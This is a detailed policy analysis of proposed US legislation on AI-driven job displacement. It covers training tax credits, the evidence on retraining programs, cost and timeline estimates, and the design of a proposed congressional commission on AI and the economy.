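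*L'impatto del Fondo nuove competenze sulla Formazione continua* (Angotti, Carolla and colleagues, 2024) found that a public fund in Italy increased companies' investment in training. Small companies were less likely to know about the fund or use it. That pattern is common. In the American study, employers receiving grants had 225 workers on average, compared with about 20 at other firms.

### Who would miss out

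The credit covers only an employer's own employees, so the 120 claims clerks Larkfield laid off would get nothing from it, nor would the workers at its outside call center or freelancers. A laid-off clerk could benefit only after finding a new employer willing to provide AI training, and until then would depend on publicly funded retraining.

The credit might help pay for layoffs. If training lets 50 clerks do the work of 170 with an AI system, Larkfield could claim 30 percent of the cost of training the 50. The training may still be worthwhile because it may help the 50 keep their jobs, but this is an odd use of money that Congress intends to help workers affected by AI.

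GovAI questions how quickly training programs could grow, including those supported by tax credits. The credit could easily pay out more money because it has no annual budget and employers wouldn't have to wait for a grant competition. But employers usually cut optional spending when business is bad, and those with losses have no tax to reduce. If AI's effects came with a recession, employers might claim less of the credit just as layoffs rose.

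### A credit for extra training only

On 16 December 2025, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Investing in American Workers Act* (S. 3489), which proposes a different credit. It would pay 20 percent of the amount by which an employer's training costs exceed its inflation-adjusted average for the previous three years. GovAI's brief covers the period when the bill was introduced but leaves it out, presumably because the bill's text never mentions AI, although Warner's announcement does.

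| | AI Workforce Training Act | Investing in American Workers Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI | Any |
| Credit | 30% of all qualifying costs | Usually 20% of the increase |
| Limit per employee | $2,500 a year | None |
| Highest-paid worker covered | No limit | About $96,000 a year |
| Quality test | Accreditation, for outside programs only | Must lead to a recognized credential |
| Travel and hotels | Seem to count if attendance requires them | Excluded |
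| Small businesses and nonprofits | No special rule | Can use up to $250,000 against payroll tax |

The $96,000 figure comes from *Warner, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Help Workers Adapt to AI-Driven Economy* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). The payroll tax option is valuable because employers owe that tax even when they make no profit. Among small businesses, only those with less than $5 million in annual receipts can use it.

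Suppose a company has spent $100,000 a year on training that qualifies under both bills. It then raises that to $150,000 and keeps it there, with no inflation. H.R. 7576 would give it $45,000 every year, including $30,000 for training it was already buying. Warner's bill would give it $10,000 in the first year, 20 percent of the extra $50,000. The higher spending would then raise the three-year average, so the credit would fall to $6,667 in the second year, $3,333 in the third, and zero from the fourth.

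Paying only for increases in spending wastes less money, but it gives employers a weak incentive to keep raising their spending. They might also have made those increases without a credit, especially while they are buying a lot of new AI software.

Warner's bill has a loophole too. An employer that had no qualifying costs in at least one of the previous three years would get a credit for 10 percent of all its qualifying costs. A company that spends a steady $100,000 a year on training would normally earn no credit. If it skipped one year, spent $200,000 the next and then returned to $100,000, it would collect $40,000 over the three years after the gap for the same total amount of training. The Dutch experience suggests that some companies would exploit this. The sponsors could fix it by limiting the 10 percent rate to employers that had no qualifying costs during the entire three years.

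### What it would cost and what Congress would learn

Neither the Congressional Budget Office nor the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills, seems to have published a cost estimate for H.R. 7576. The cost could vary widely. If employers claimed the maximum for 1.6 million people, about 1 percent of American workers, the credits would total $4 billion a year. Employers would also take smaller deductions, which would reduce the net cost to about $3.2 billion, not far below the Senate's draft budget for WIOA and apprenticeships.

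Virginia's experience suggests a far lower cost. Its 35 percent credit for worker training went to five businesses in five years, according to *Workforce & Industry Incentives* (2025) by JLARC, the state legislature's auditors. Awards averaged $172,000 a year, and businesses used about a quarter of that on their tax returns. At the same award rate per resident, a national credit would cost less than $7 million a year.

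The auditors blamed small payments, paperwork, low awareness and a lack of state tax to offset. The federal credit would be more attractive, because Virginia paid no more than $1,000 per worker and employers generally owe more federal tax than state tax. Still, JLARC advised Virginia to let its credit expire and consider a grant for apprenticeships instead. The credit expired in July 2025.

To address low awareness, H.R. 7576 would give the Treasury, Labor and Commerce departments 180 days to start a publicity campaign. The campaign would include webinars and materials in several languages, which small business centers, trade associations and workforce boards would hand out. The bill authorizes no money for this. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Virginia publicized an earlier retraining credit and only two companies applied in a year.

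The three departments would report to Congress within 360 days of enactment and every year after, but only about the campaign and its "measurable outcomes", which might include how many people watched a webinar. The bill doesn't require anyone to find out how many workers got training because of the credit, what they learned or whether they kept their jobs. The credit also has no end date that would force Congress to ask those questions before renewing it.

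The bill has gained one sponsor, but BillTrack50 shows no action since the day it was introduced and referred to committee. In June 2026 Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House, also proposed tax credits for companies that train and hire workers for AI, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026).

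## Does retraining help displaced workers, and could it grow fast enough?

GovAI also questions whether the training in these bills could expand quickly enough if AI eliminates jobs faster than earlier technologies did. The evidence on whether such training helps is mixed. A national randomized trial found that federally funded training did not increase earnings, while smaller trials of courses for particular industries found large increases.

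Earnings are a better test of retraining than whether people find work. According to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, most of the income displaced workers lose comes from lower pay in their next job rather than from unemployment. A course that got people back to work a month sooner at the same low pay would recover little of that lost income.

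### The national trial of federal programs

In 2008 DOL launched a trial of its programs for adults and dislocated workers, which then operated under WIOA's predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act. The main results are in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, from 2017. Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica, a research firm, used a lottery to divide more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen areas into three groups:

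- One group could use everything the job centers offered, including funded training.
- Another could get help from staff, such as one-on-one advice, but no funded training for the first 15 months.
- The last could use only the basic services open to everyone.

Staff help raised earnings. In surveys covering 30 months, people who could get it earned about $7,100 (20 percent) more than those limited to basic services. Government wage records showed a smaller gain of about $3,300 (7 percent) over 36 months. Both gains are large for a service that averaged 27 extra minutes of one-on-one help, plus more workshops and skills assessments. Mathematica calculated that the extra taxes people paid exceeded what the service cost taxpayers.

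Adding funded training to staff help produced no measurable gain. But the lottery determined only who could get federal money for a course, and many people without it paid for one themselves or found another sponsor. Over 30 months, 50 percent of the group with access to funded training enrolled in a course, compared with 41 percent of the group that had only staff help. If training raised each trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, the nine-point gap in enrollment would make the first group's average pay only $90 higher than the second's, a difference the trial could easily have missed.

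It therefore doesn't prove that training is useless, but some of the other findings are discouraging. Only 41 percent of the people with full access who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it, and about one in five trainees with full access left a course before finishing. Yet 60 percent of people with full access were very satisfied with their job center, compared with 44 percent of those who got only staff help, so a satisfaction survey would have made the training look like a success.

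The timing was also bad. Unemployment averaged about 8 percent in 2012, when most people joined the trial, and funding for the two programs was at its lowest in more than a decade. Many areas ran out of training money.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

From 1962 until it lapsed in 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered training and income support to people who lost jobs because of imports. It is the closest American precedent for a program for workers displaced by AI, and officials and AI companies have cited it as a model. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reviewed the program's history and found that it failed to reach most of the workers it was meant to help.

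The best-known evaluations disagree about whether it helped the people it did reach. In 2012 Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

Benjamin Hyman reached a more favorable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, using 20 years of earnings records. Each group of workers had its application assigned almost at random to a DOL investigator, and some investigators were much more lenient than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers whose chances of approval differed by luck. Leibenluft reports that those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during the course but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where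 training was short.

Hyman's method accounts better for hidden differences between participants and other workers. The study also covers ten years, while Mathematica's covers only four, including the Great Recession. Strictly speaking, though, Hyman's method measures the effect on borderline cases, which one investigator would approve and another would reject.

Another part of the program, wage insurance, replaced some of the lost pay when people over 50 took a lower-paid job. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff. They found that wage insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought in more revenue than it cost.

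Even a good program has little effect if it reaches few displaced workers. Economists estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Part of the trouble was that officials had to decide whether imports had caused each job loss. The 1962 law required imports to be the major cause, and for more than six years officials approved none of the 26 applications. Approval rates later swung with politics, from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent over the next two years. The pilots in the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act could have the same problem, because they would require automation to be the cause. Leibenluft would rather improve help for all displaced workers and treat anything specific to AI as a supplement.

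### Courses built around one industry

The most encouraging evidence comes from "sectoral" programs, which community organizations usually run. They choose an industry where local employers are hiring at good wages, screen applicants, and teach technical skills and workplace habits. They then help participants find jobs and often stay in touch afterward. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomized evaluations with a total of 6,465 participants.

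| Evaluation | Main fields | Change in earnings in year 2 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Computer repair, health care, construction, manufacturing | +29% | No later follow-up |
| WorkAdvance | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport, environmental cleanup | +14% | +12% in the seventh year |
| Year Up (ages 18 to 24) | IT, business and finance | +39% | +34% in year 5 |
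| Project Quest | Health care | Slightly negative, as most were still studying | +15% in year 11 |

These programs changed what people did far more than the federally funded training in the national trial did. At Per Scholas, a New York provider of IT training in the WorkAdvance trial, 54 percent of the program group earned a relevant credential, compared with 8 percent of the control group. Access to the federally funded training raised the share with any training credential only from 24 to 29 percent. The sectoral trials were therefore much better able to detect an effect.

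Katz and colleagues found that the lasting gains from the courses came mainly from higher hourly pay, not from more people working. Eighteen months after joining Year Up, 46 percent of participants had a job paying at least $15 an hour, compared with 15 percent of the control group.

Screening makes it harder to apply these results to everyone who loses a job. Applicants had to meet requirements that could include a drug test or a minimum level of math and reading, and attending the interviews also tested their motivation. Because the lottery came after the screening, the gains are real for the people who got in, but nobody knows how the applicants who were screened out would have done. Most participants also had low incomes and no college degree, so a course that was a big step up for them might still leave a laid-off insurance manager earning much less than before.

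Copying a good program can work, but doesn't always. Two of the four WorkAdvance providers essentially built their programs for the trial, and both seem to have raised participants' earnings. A third, St. Nick's Alliance, had run vocational courses for ten years but had little effect on earnings.

Individual gains can also overstate the benefit to the country, since a graduate may take a job that somebody else would have got. In a French experiment that Katz and colleagues cite, job-search help came substantially at the expense of other job seekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Katz and colleagues think sectoral programs are less prone to this because they aim at jobs that employers struggle to fill. If AI eliminated many jobs at once, there might be fewer such openings.

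### Retraining people from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It uses records of WIOA-funded occupational training from 2012 to 2024 and matches each trainee with a similar person who got only job search help. For people from highly exposed occupations, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024.

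Most of that gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and a smaller part came from courses that teach skills for working with AI. In an earlier version of the study, with data to 2023, Hyman and colleagues estimated an average gain of $1,470 a quarter for trainees from highly exposed occupations. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040, or 29 percent less. This weakens the case for bills that favor technology courses, though AI training may help people who still have jobs in a way that it doesn't help displaced workers.

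The gains are surprisingly large compared with the national trial, which made a similar comparison and found none. One reason may be that employers were short of workers in 2022 and more willing to hire trainees. But the earlier version included only people with earnings in all six quarters studied, three before the program and three after, so it excluded anyone who trained and then found no work. Only 22 percent of the training records had complete occupation codes.

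Caseworkers also decide who gets training, and they may pick people who would have done well anyway, for reasons the matching doesn't account for. The national trial is better evidence about cause and effect, but it predates today's AI, so although retraining probably helps some exposed workers, nobody knows by how much.

### Who would find it hardest to change jobs

AI exposure alone is a poor guide to who needs help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) ranks 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The ranking gives equal weight to workers' savings after debts, how similar their skills are to those used in other occupations, the density of jobs where they live, and the share aged 55 or older. Manning also co-wrote the GovAI brief.

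An adaptability score of 14 in the table means the average worker in the occupation is better placed to adapt than 14 percent of American workers.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptability | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, excluding legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
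| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

About 37.1 million people work in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Manning and Aguirre found that 26.5 million of them are in occupations with above-average adaptability, while 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptability. General office clerks and the secretaries in the first row make up more than two-thirds of those 6.1 million.

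These 6.1 million people are spread fairly evenly around the country. In 90 percent of metropolitan and smaller urban areas, they make up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of workers, with the highest shares in college towns and state capitals. A program that responds mainly to mass layoffs could easily miss them if, for example, a university cut two secretaries in each of 20 departments over several years. They also tend to have little saved, so a free course may not be enough if they can't afford to stop earning while they take it.

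The ranking does not forecast layoffs, and it hides differences within occupations. A young secretary in Chicago with a year's pay in savings would cope much better than the occupation's average suggests. Manning and Aguirre also warn that AI could change the relationships behind the index. If AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations, people with "transferable" skills might have no other occupation in which to use them.

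### Choosing what to teach

Even an effective training program can prepare people for work that AI soon takes over. All three programs in the earliest trial of sectoral training raised earnings by at least 27 percent in the second year. One of them, Jewish Vocational Service in Boston, trained people for clerical and medical office jobs. Medical secretaries are now among the workers highly exposed to AI who would find it hardest to adapt.

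Good training providers can change what they teach. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s, then moved to a wider range of IT skills, and raised trainees' earnings both times. It relied on employers to know what they would need, which may be harder now. Ken Clark, who runs Indianapolis's workforce board, told senators in July 2026 that many smaller employers there were still trying to understand AI, and that little was known about what they wanted from it. In *AI Is Not the Story We've Been Told*, Clark (2026) suggests teaching critical thinking, communication and judgment, and making sure people can use ordinary office software before they learn about AI.

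That advice is sensible but hard to turn into a course whose graduates employers will pay more. The sectoral programs taught workplace skills alongside technical ones. Two WorkAdvance providers at first placed many people straight into jobs, and Katz and colleagues found signs that results improved after these providers shifted toward more technical training.

Shorter courses reduce the risk that AI changes the job before the student graduates. Per Scholas's course took 15 weeks, while Project Quest's students spent one to three years at college. But longer training can lead to work such as nursing, which is harder to automate and pays well.

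Moving people into work less exposed to AI has limits too. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks going into child care. AI can do little of that job, but many new applicants could still make it harder to find work or push down pay. The effect is negligible if a program trains 200 people in a city, but not if it trains 20,000.

### How many people the money could train

In the national trial, training cost an average of $3,223 per person with full access. Half of those people never enrolled, so the cost per trainee was about $6,400 in 2012 dollars. At that price, the $90 million for worker training in the Workforce of the Future Act would train about 14,000 people, and the $40 million a year for dislocated worker grants in the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act would train about 6,250 people a year.

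Both figures assume every dollar goes to courses. Prices have risen by more than 40 percent since 2012, and Mathematica suspects that trainees' answers understated the full cost. But taxpayers covered only a little under half of the cost in the trial, and trainees paid the rest. If that split continued, the grants could reach roughly twice as many people, though many who have just lost a job could not afford their share.

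The programs with better results have a wide range of costs.

| Program | Cost per person | People trained for $90 million | People trained a year for $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas (WorkAdvance) | $4,459 | 20,200 | 9,000 |
| Federal programs in the national trial | $6,400 | 14,000 | 6,250 |
| Project Quest, excluding colleges' own costs | $10,500 | 8,600 | 3,800 |
| Year Up | $23,135 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

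Year Up may be good value despite its high price, because within five years it produced $1.66 in benefits for every dollar spent. But at that price, a fixed grant would train far fewer people.

Employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The $90 million could train 14,000 people, less than 1 percent of that number. The comparison is a little unfair because most people who lose a job don't need a new occupation, so the next table uses narrower groups. If Congress provided all $290 million of the two authorizations, it would pay for about 45,000 trainees over five years at $6,400 each.

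| Group | People | Cost of training all of them | Share that $290 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts that employers blamed on AI, January–November 2026 | 142,393 | $0.9 billion | 32% |
| Jobs lost to Chinese imports, upper estimate | 2 million | $12.8 billion | 2.3% |
| Highly exposed workers least able to adapt | 6.1 million | $39 billion | 0.7% |
| Extra unemployed people if the rate rose from 4 to 10 percent | About 10 million | $64 billion | 0.5% |

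The last row uses 10 percent, the low end of the unemployment range Dario Amodei warned of in 2025. Not all the workers in that row would want a course, but training even half of them would cost $32 billion, about eight times what Senate appropriators proposed for WIOA and apprenticeships in fiscal year 2026.

The funding in the bills is reasonable for pilots and could make a real difference if AI layoffs stayed near their present level, but it would make almost none in the scenario that worries Amodei. Congress can raise spending quickly in an emergency, but it can't add thousands of good instructors as quickly. The largest single site in the sectoral trials had 698 people, including its control group, so training 45,000 people would take more than 60 programs of that size.

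### From enactment to the first graduates

Training under a bill's grants can't start until DOL has awarded them, and grants under the Workforce of the Future Act must also wait for the federal list of occupations. The timetable below assumes that money is available the day the bill becomes law and that DOL needs about four months to invite applications and choose winners, as it did for its 2026 AI retraining grants. In the national trial, a typical trainee started a course about three months after joining and finished five months later.

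| Step | Workforce of the Future Act | Pilots in the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act |
|---|---|---|
| Interim list of occupations | Month 6 | Not needed |
| Grants awarded | Month 10 | Month 4 |
| Typical trainee starts | Month 13 | Month 7 |
| Typical trainee finishes | Month 18 | Month 12 |
| Last date for advice to Congress or a four-year project's results | Month 70 | Month 64 |

Someone on a two-week course could finish sooner, but most of the likely surprises would cause delay. Congress may take months to provide the money, new grantees need time to hire teachers, and the departments could publish the list late. After Congress set up a program in 1993 for communities that lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada, officials took more than three years to start paying out money.

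AI can improve a lot in eighteen months. The top score on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects, rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

### Test first or expand now

Clark supports the PREPARE Act because it would give workforce boards better information before they act. He expects AI to change far more jobs than it eliminates, much as email and the internet did. If he is right, a huge retraining program would teach many people skills they don't need, possibly for jobs that don't exist. The national trial's disappointing results are another reason to test a program before expanding it.

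Leibenluft agrees that the scale of displacement is highly uncertain, but he wants the government to prepare now to provide help quickly and in proportion to the disruption, because the trade program was usually too small and too slow. Waiting for proof could also delay help for years. DOL launched the national trial in 2008 and published the 30-month results nine years later, so a similar trial that began in 2027 would report in 2036.

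Trials don't have to take that long. Researchers measured WorkAdvance's gains about two years after people joined, and DOL can assign places by lottery whenever a course has more applicants than seats, without turning away anyone it could have taken. The first new money could also go to programs that have already passed a randomized trial. Pilots are most useful for testing what those trials didn't, such as retraining 55-year-old secretaries with little savings.

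Staff help is the easiest part to expand. In the national trial, workshops, assessments, counseling and similar services cost about $620 per person in the group that received staff help but no funded training. At that price, $40 million would serve about 64,500 people a year, roughly ten times as many as it could train. Counselors also don't need a ten-year forecast to direct people to employers who are hiring now. But the French experiment shows that when jobs are scarce, helping one person find work may leave another without it.

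## The Economy of the Future Commission Act: a commission to draft AI and labor policy

The Economy of the Future Commission Act would set up a temporary commission of lawmakers and outside experts to recommend what Congress should do about AI's economic effects. The bill itself would create no program for workers or employers. Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced it in the Senate in March 2026, and Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs introduced it in the House in April.

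### Who would sit on it

The four party leaders in Congress would appoint the ten voting members within 45 days of enactment. Under the bill's text, each leader would pick one sitting member of their own chamber, and the other six would be nationally known experts in AI, education, workforce retraining or taxation. FedScoop incorrectly reported that all ten would come from Congress. The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would also join as nonvoting members.

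The two versions divide the seats differently. The table assumes that leaders appoint people who side with their own party.

| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 10 | 12 |
| Appointed by each majority leader or Speaker | 3 | 3 |
| Appointed by each minority leader | 2 | 3 |
| Sitting members of Congress | 4 | 4 |
| Outside experts | 6 | 8 |
| Split if one party leads both chambers | 6–4 | 6–6 |
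| Split if each party leads one chamber | 5–5 | 6–6 |
| Votes needed if everyone votes | 6 | 7 |

Both bills call for "consensus" recommendations but let a simple majority of those voting adopt them. Under the Senate bill, a party that led both chambers could pass its own proposals 6–4 and call them a consensus. The House version is better on this point because neither side could win alone if every member voted.

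The quorum rule is even looser. Seven members make a quorum, and the bills don't exclude the nonvoting deputy secretaries from the count. Taken literally, the bills would let four deputy secretaries and three voting members hold a meeting at which two votes could adopt a recommendation. The sponsors could fix this by counting only voting members toward the quorum.

The co-chairs would have to be a Democrat and a Republican from different chambers. The party leaders would choose them jointly, and the bill has no tiebreaker if they can't agree.

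Leaders may not appoint anyone with a "personal or financial interest" in the commission's work. A strict reading would exclude an engineer who owns shares in an AI company, and perhaps a college president whose school could win training grants, while a loose reading would exclude almost nobody. Neither bill reserves a seat for a union or an employer.

### What it would study, and with what powers

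The commission would evaluate and make recommendations on government data, workforce programs, education, and the safety net, four subjects close to those of the other five bills. It would also have to make recommendations on ten more subjects, including data centers' demand for energy, safety rules for self-driving vehicles, supply chains for robotics, and whether small businesses should use AI models that anyone can download. Most of these ten have little to do with helping people who lose their jobs, and working on them would leave less of the staff's few months for the other subjects.

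The bill itself gives the commission $5.25 million to spend, whereas the other bills don't themselves fund most of their grants. Fifteen staff costing $200,000 a year each would use up about $4.25 million in 17 months, roughly the longest the commission would last if it met its deadlines. Federal agencies could lend it more staff for free.

The commission's strongest power would be to issue subpoenas. It could demand the usage records that the PREPARE Act would only ask AI companies to volunteer, and it could make executives testify under oath. Both co-chairs would normally have to sign a subpoena, so either party could block one. A witness who refused to comply could be prosecuted for contempt of Congress, but the prosecution can take longer than the commission would exist.

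The public might see little of this work, because the commission would be exempt from federal laws on open advisory meetings and freedom of information. It would have to publish its interim report. It would send its final report to congressional committees and four cabinet secretaries, and would probably publish it too, though the bill doesn't require that.

### The estimates due after seven months

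In its interim report, the commission would have to estimate how much AI will change employment within five and ten years of enactment, for every industry at the most detailed level of the federal classification. There are about 1,000 such industries, so it would need about 2,000 estimates. The commission might not first meet until two months after enactment, which would leave five months to produce them.

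Unlike the PREPARE Act's forecasts of total employment, these estimates would have to isolate AI's effect, which GovAI doubts anyone can do reliably. They would also cover industries rather than occupations, so insurers' hiring of engineers could hide the loss of thousands of claims clerk jobs.

The commission must state its level of confidence in the estimates, and an honest level would often be low. The Act would not require anyone to score the estimates for accuracy later, and the commission would have shut down years before the first ones could be checked.

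The commission would also have to publish estimates of federal revenue five and ten years ahead and comment on whether AI is likely to raise or lower it. This is more manageable because the Congressional Budget Office already projects revenue over ten years. The estimates would be useful because AI could shift income from wages to profits, and taxes on wages fund much of Social Security.

If Congress passed the PREPARE Act on the same day as the Commission Act, the first PREPARE forecasts could arrive in month 14, a month after the commission's final report. The Workforce of the Future Act's study would fit the commission's schedule better, because its reports would be due after six months and a year.

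### When the reports would arrive

Both versions will lapse in January, so the bill can realistically become law only after someone reintroduces it in the new Congress. Suppose it became law unusually quickly, on 1 February 2027.

| Step | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders appoint members | 45 days after enactment | 18 March 2027 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | 2 April 2027 |
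| Interim report | 7 months after enactment | 1 September 2027 |
| Final report | 13 months after enactment | 1 March 2028 |
| Four cabinet secretaries assess the final report | 60 days after the report | 30 April 2028 |
| Commission ends | 120-day period after the report | 28 June 2028 |

Thirteen months is also how long the top score on the Remote Labor Index, the freelance-work test, took to rise more than sixteenfold.

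The two earlier commissions described below each took about a year and a half from enactment to final report. This suggests that the new commission would finish late, though it could finish early.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section*, the bill's rules on meetings, votes, powers, staff and pay replicate those of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in August 2018 to devise a strategy against cyberattacks. That commission also had ten congressional appointees, four of them sitting members of Congress, and four officials from the executive branch.

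Its final report, in March 2020, made 82 recommendations. Its staff also wrote more than 50 legislative proposals, with bill text for recommendations that required a new law. Writing the text saved committees a lot of work and forced the commissioners to settle details that a general recommendation could leave vague.

The commissioners in Congress then pushed the proposals. Three of the four, including both co-chairs, sat on the armed services committees, which write the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than six decades, so measures that would never get their own vote can pass as part of it. The defense law finalized on 1 January 2021, less than ten months after the report, included about 25 of the recommendations, or roughly 30 percent. One was to create the post of National Cyber Director in the White House. Rounds saw this process firsthand, as he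 chaired the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity at the time.

Later laws enacted more of the commission's recommendations. In 2024 CSC 2.0, a nonprofit project that continues the commission's work, counted about 80 percent of them as implemented or nearly so. That figure includes steps agencies took on their own, so the share that became law is lower. In 2025 the project reported that progress had reversed for the first time, partly because of staff cuts at the government's cybersecurity agency.

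The commission wanted each chamber to create a single committee for cybersecurity, which would have taken power from existing committees, and Congress did not do it. Congress also did not pass the national data privacy law that the commission recommended, a subject on which the parties had been deadlocked for years.

Taxes and unemployment insurance seem closer to privacy than to cyber defense, because the parties disagree about them and they belong to the tax committees, not the committees that write the defense bill. A commission on AI and jobs might therefore get its proposals on data or federal research into a defense law fairly easily, but fail to get Congress to pass the ones that matter most to displaced workers.

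The new bill also asks only for "legislative recommendations", not draft legislation, so the commission could submit a few paragraphs on why benefits should be more generous. It would be free to draft full bills, but the sponsors should require it to, since that was the most useful thing its predecessor, the Solarium Commission, did.

### The automation commission of 1964

Congress also created a commission on technology and jobs in August 1964, when unemployment was about 5 percent and many people expected automation to push it far higher. President Lyndon Johnson appointed 14 people from outside government to the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, including the union leader Walter Reuther, the IBM chairman Thomas Watson Jr. and the economist Robert Solow.

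Their report, *Technology and the American Economy*, came out in February 1966. It concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and attributed most of the high unemployment of the preceding years to weak growth in demand. This view held up well, as unemployment stayed below 4 percent for most of the next four years.

The commission's recommendations were much bolder than its diagnosis. It proposed that the government create public service jobs, starting with about 500,000, for people who could not find work, and guarantee a minimum income to poor families. It also proposed two years of free education beyond high school and a national computer system to match workers with vacancies.

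Congress enacted none of the commission's big proposals at the time. By the month of the report, unemployment had fallen below 4 percent, and the Vietnam War was taking up more of the budget. The House passed a form of guaranteed income in 1970, but the Senate did not. Congress did fund public service jobs in 1971, on a smaller scale, after unemployment had risen to about 6 percent. The commission deserves little credit for that program, because Congress created it five years after the report in response to a recession.

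None of the earlier commission's members could introduce or vote for a bill, a weakness that the Solarium model corrects. But the larger problem was that Congress had stopped worrying, and different commissioners would not have changed that. The new commission could have the same problem if AI's effects stayed small through 2027. If AI instead began to displace workers rapidly, the final report would come too late to shape the first response.

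### Working across committees

The best argument for a commission is that no single congressional committee controls enough of the law on AI and labor. Denise, the hypothetical service agent who retrained as a medical assistant, ran out of unemployment benefits three months before her course ended. A bill that made benefits last as long as approved training would involve both the Senate's labor committee, which handles job training, and its Finance Committee, which handles unemployment insurance. The House also divides this work between two committees, and appropriators in both chambers decide how much money the training gets.

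A commission could let members of different committees work out such a bill together. The Senate version tells the leaders to try to cover 12 committees with their four appointees from Congress, or three each. That is possible for senators, who sit on several committees, but not really for House members. Three of the six House committees on the list (Appropriations, Energy and Commerce, and Ways and Means) normally don't share members, so two people can't represent all three. The House bill drops this instruction.

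Even if the commission agreed on proposals, no committee would have to hold a hearing on them and neither chamber would have to vote. Other commission bills go further. Representative Huizenga's *Fiscal Commission Act* (2025), on the federal budget, for example, defines an "implementing bill" as one containing only text that its commission approves. Warner and Rounds could add a similar definition and require the relevant committees to vote on the text within, say, 60 days. Many committee chairs would resist giving up control over their agendas, and the requirement could make their bill harder to pass.

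Without it, the proposals would depend on the four commissioners in Congress and on the time left to pass them. Under the timetable above, there would be about ten months between the final report and the end of that Congress, with a presidential election in between. The Solarium Commission had almost exactly as long in 2020, also an election year, but it could use the defense bill to pass its proposals.

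### Who supports it, and the case against

Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said she constantly hears from young people who are "absolutely terrified" that AI will take their jobs, and that Congress needs to find out whether they are right, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Rounds, another sponsor, is more interested in keeping the United States ahead of its competitors, which may explain why the list of topics is so long.

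*Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) lists an unusually broad group of endorsers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the human resources association SHRM. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation also supports the bill, though its president attacked the Clarity Act as a "scarlet letter" for employers. Another endorser, the Alliance for Secure AI, warns that advanced AI could put Americans' economic security at risk.

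People who disagree this much can all support the bill because it doesn't commit them to any policy. A company that would oppose a new tax on AI can still endorse a commission that might propose one. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that the same groups would support what the commission proposes. No labor union is on the list, although several endorsed the Workforce of the Future Act.

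Josh New of SeedAI, another supporter, argued that there are still "far more questions than answers" about AI's economic effects, and that Congress needs sober analysis instead of confident predictions. His argument is a good reason to study the subject, but it fits poorly with a bill that requires 2,000 predictions in seven months.

Few critics have discussed the bill. The main objection, that Congress should be acting instead of studying, comes from people commenting on AI policy in general. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, complained that the Senate had yet to consider comprehensive legislation almost two years after a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy. It argued that America's workers "cannot afford to wait". Rounds was one of the four senators who wrote that roadmap, and Congress has mostly not acted on its recommendations.

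Congress is also getting advice from private groups. On 2 December 2026, a task force run by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, released 19 recommendations on AI and work, to be designed or carried out ideally within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*. The project's advocacy arm also endorsed Warner's bill. Another private commission, led by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former House Speaker Paul Ryan, plans to spend a year writing policy "playbooks" for several possible futures, according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*. Both groups can start work without an act of Congress, but they can't issue subpoenas.

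These efforts make another general survey of ideas less necessary and strengthen the case for a commission that would take the best existing proposals, get members of both parties to agree on the wording, and introduce the result. Such a commission could skip most of the industry estimates and might not need 13 months.

The bill doesn't stop Congress from acting while the commission works, which weakens the objection about delay. Better surveys or a randomized trial of training could go ahead in the meantime. The danger is political, because leaders who dislike a proposal could say they are waiting for the final report.

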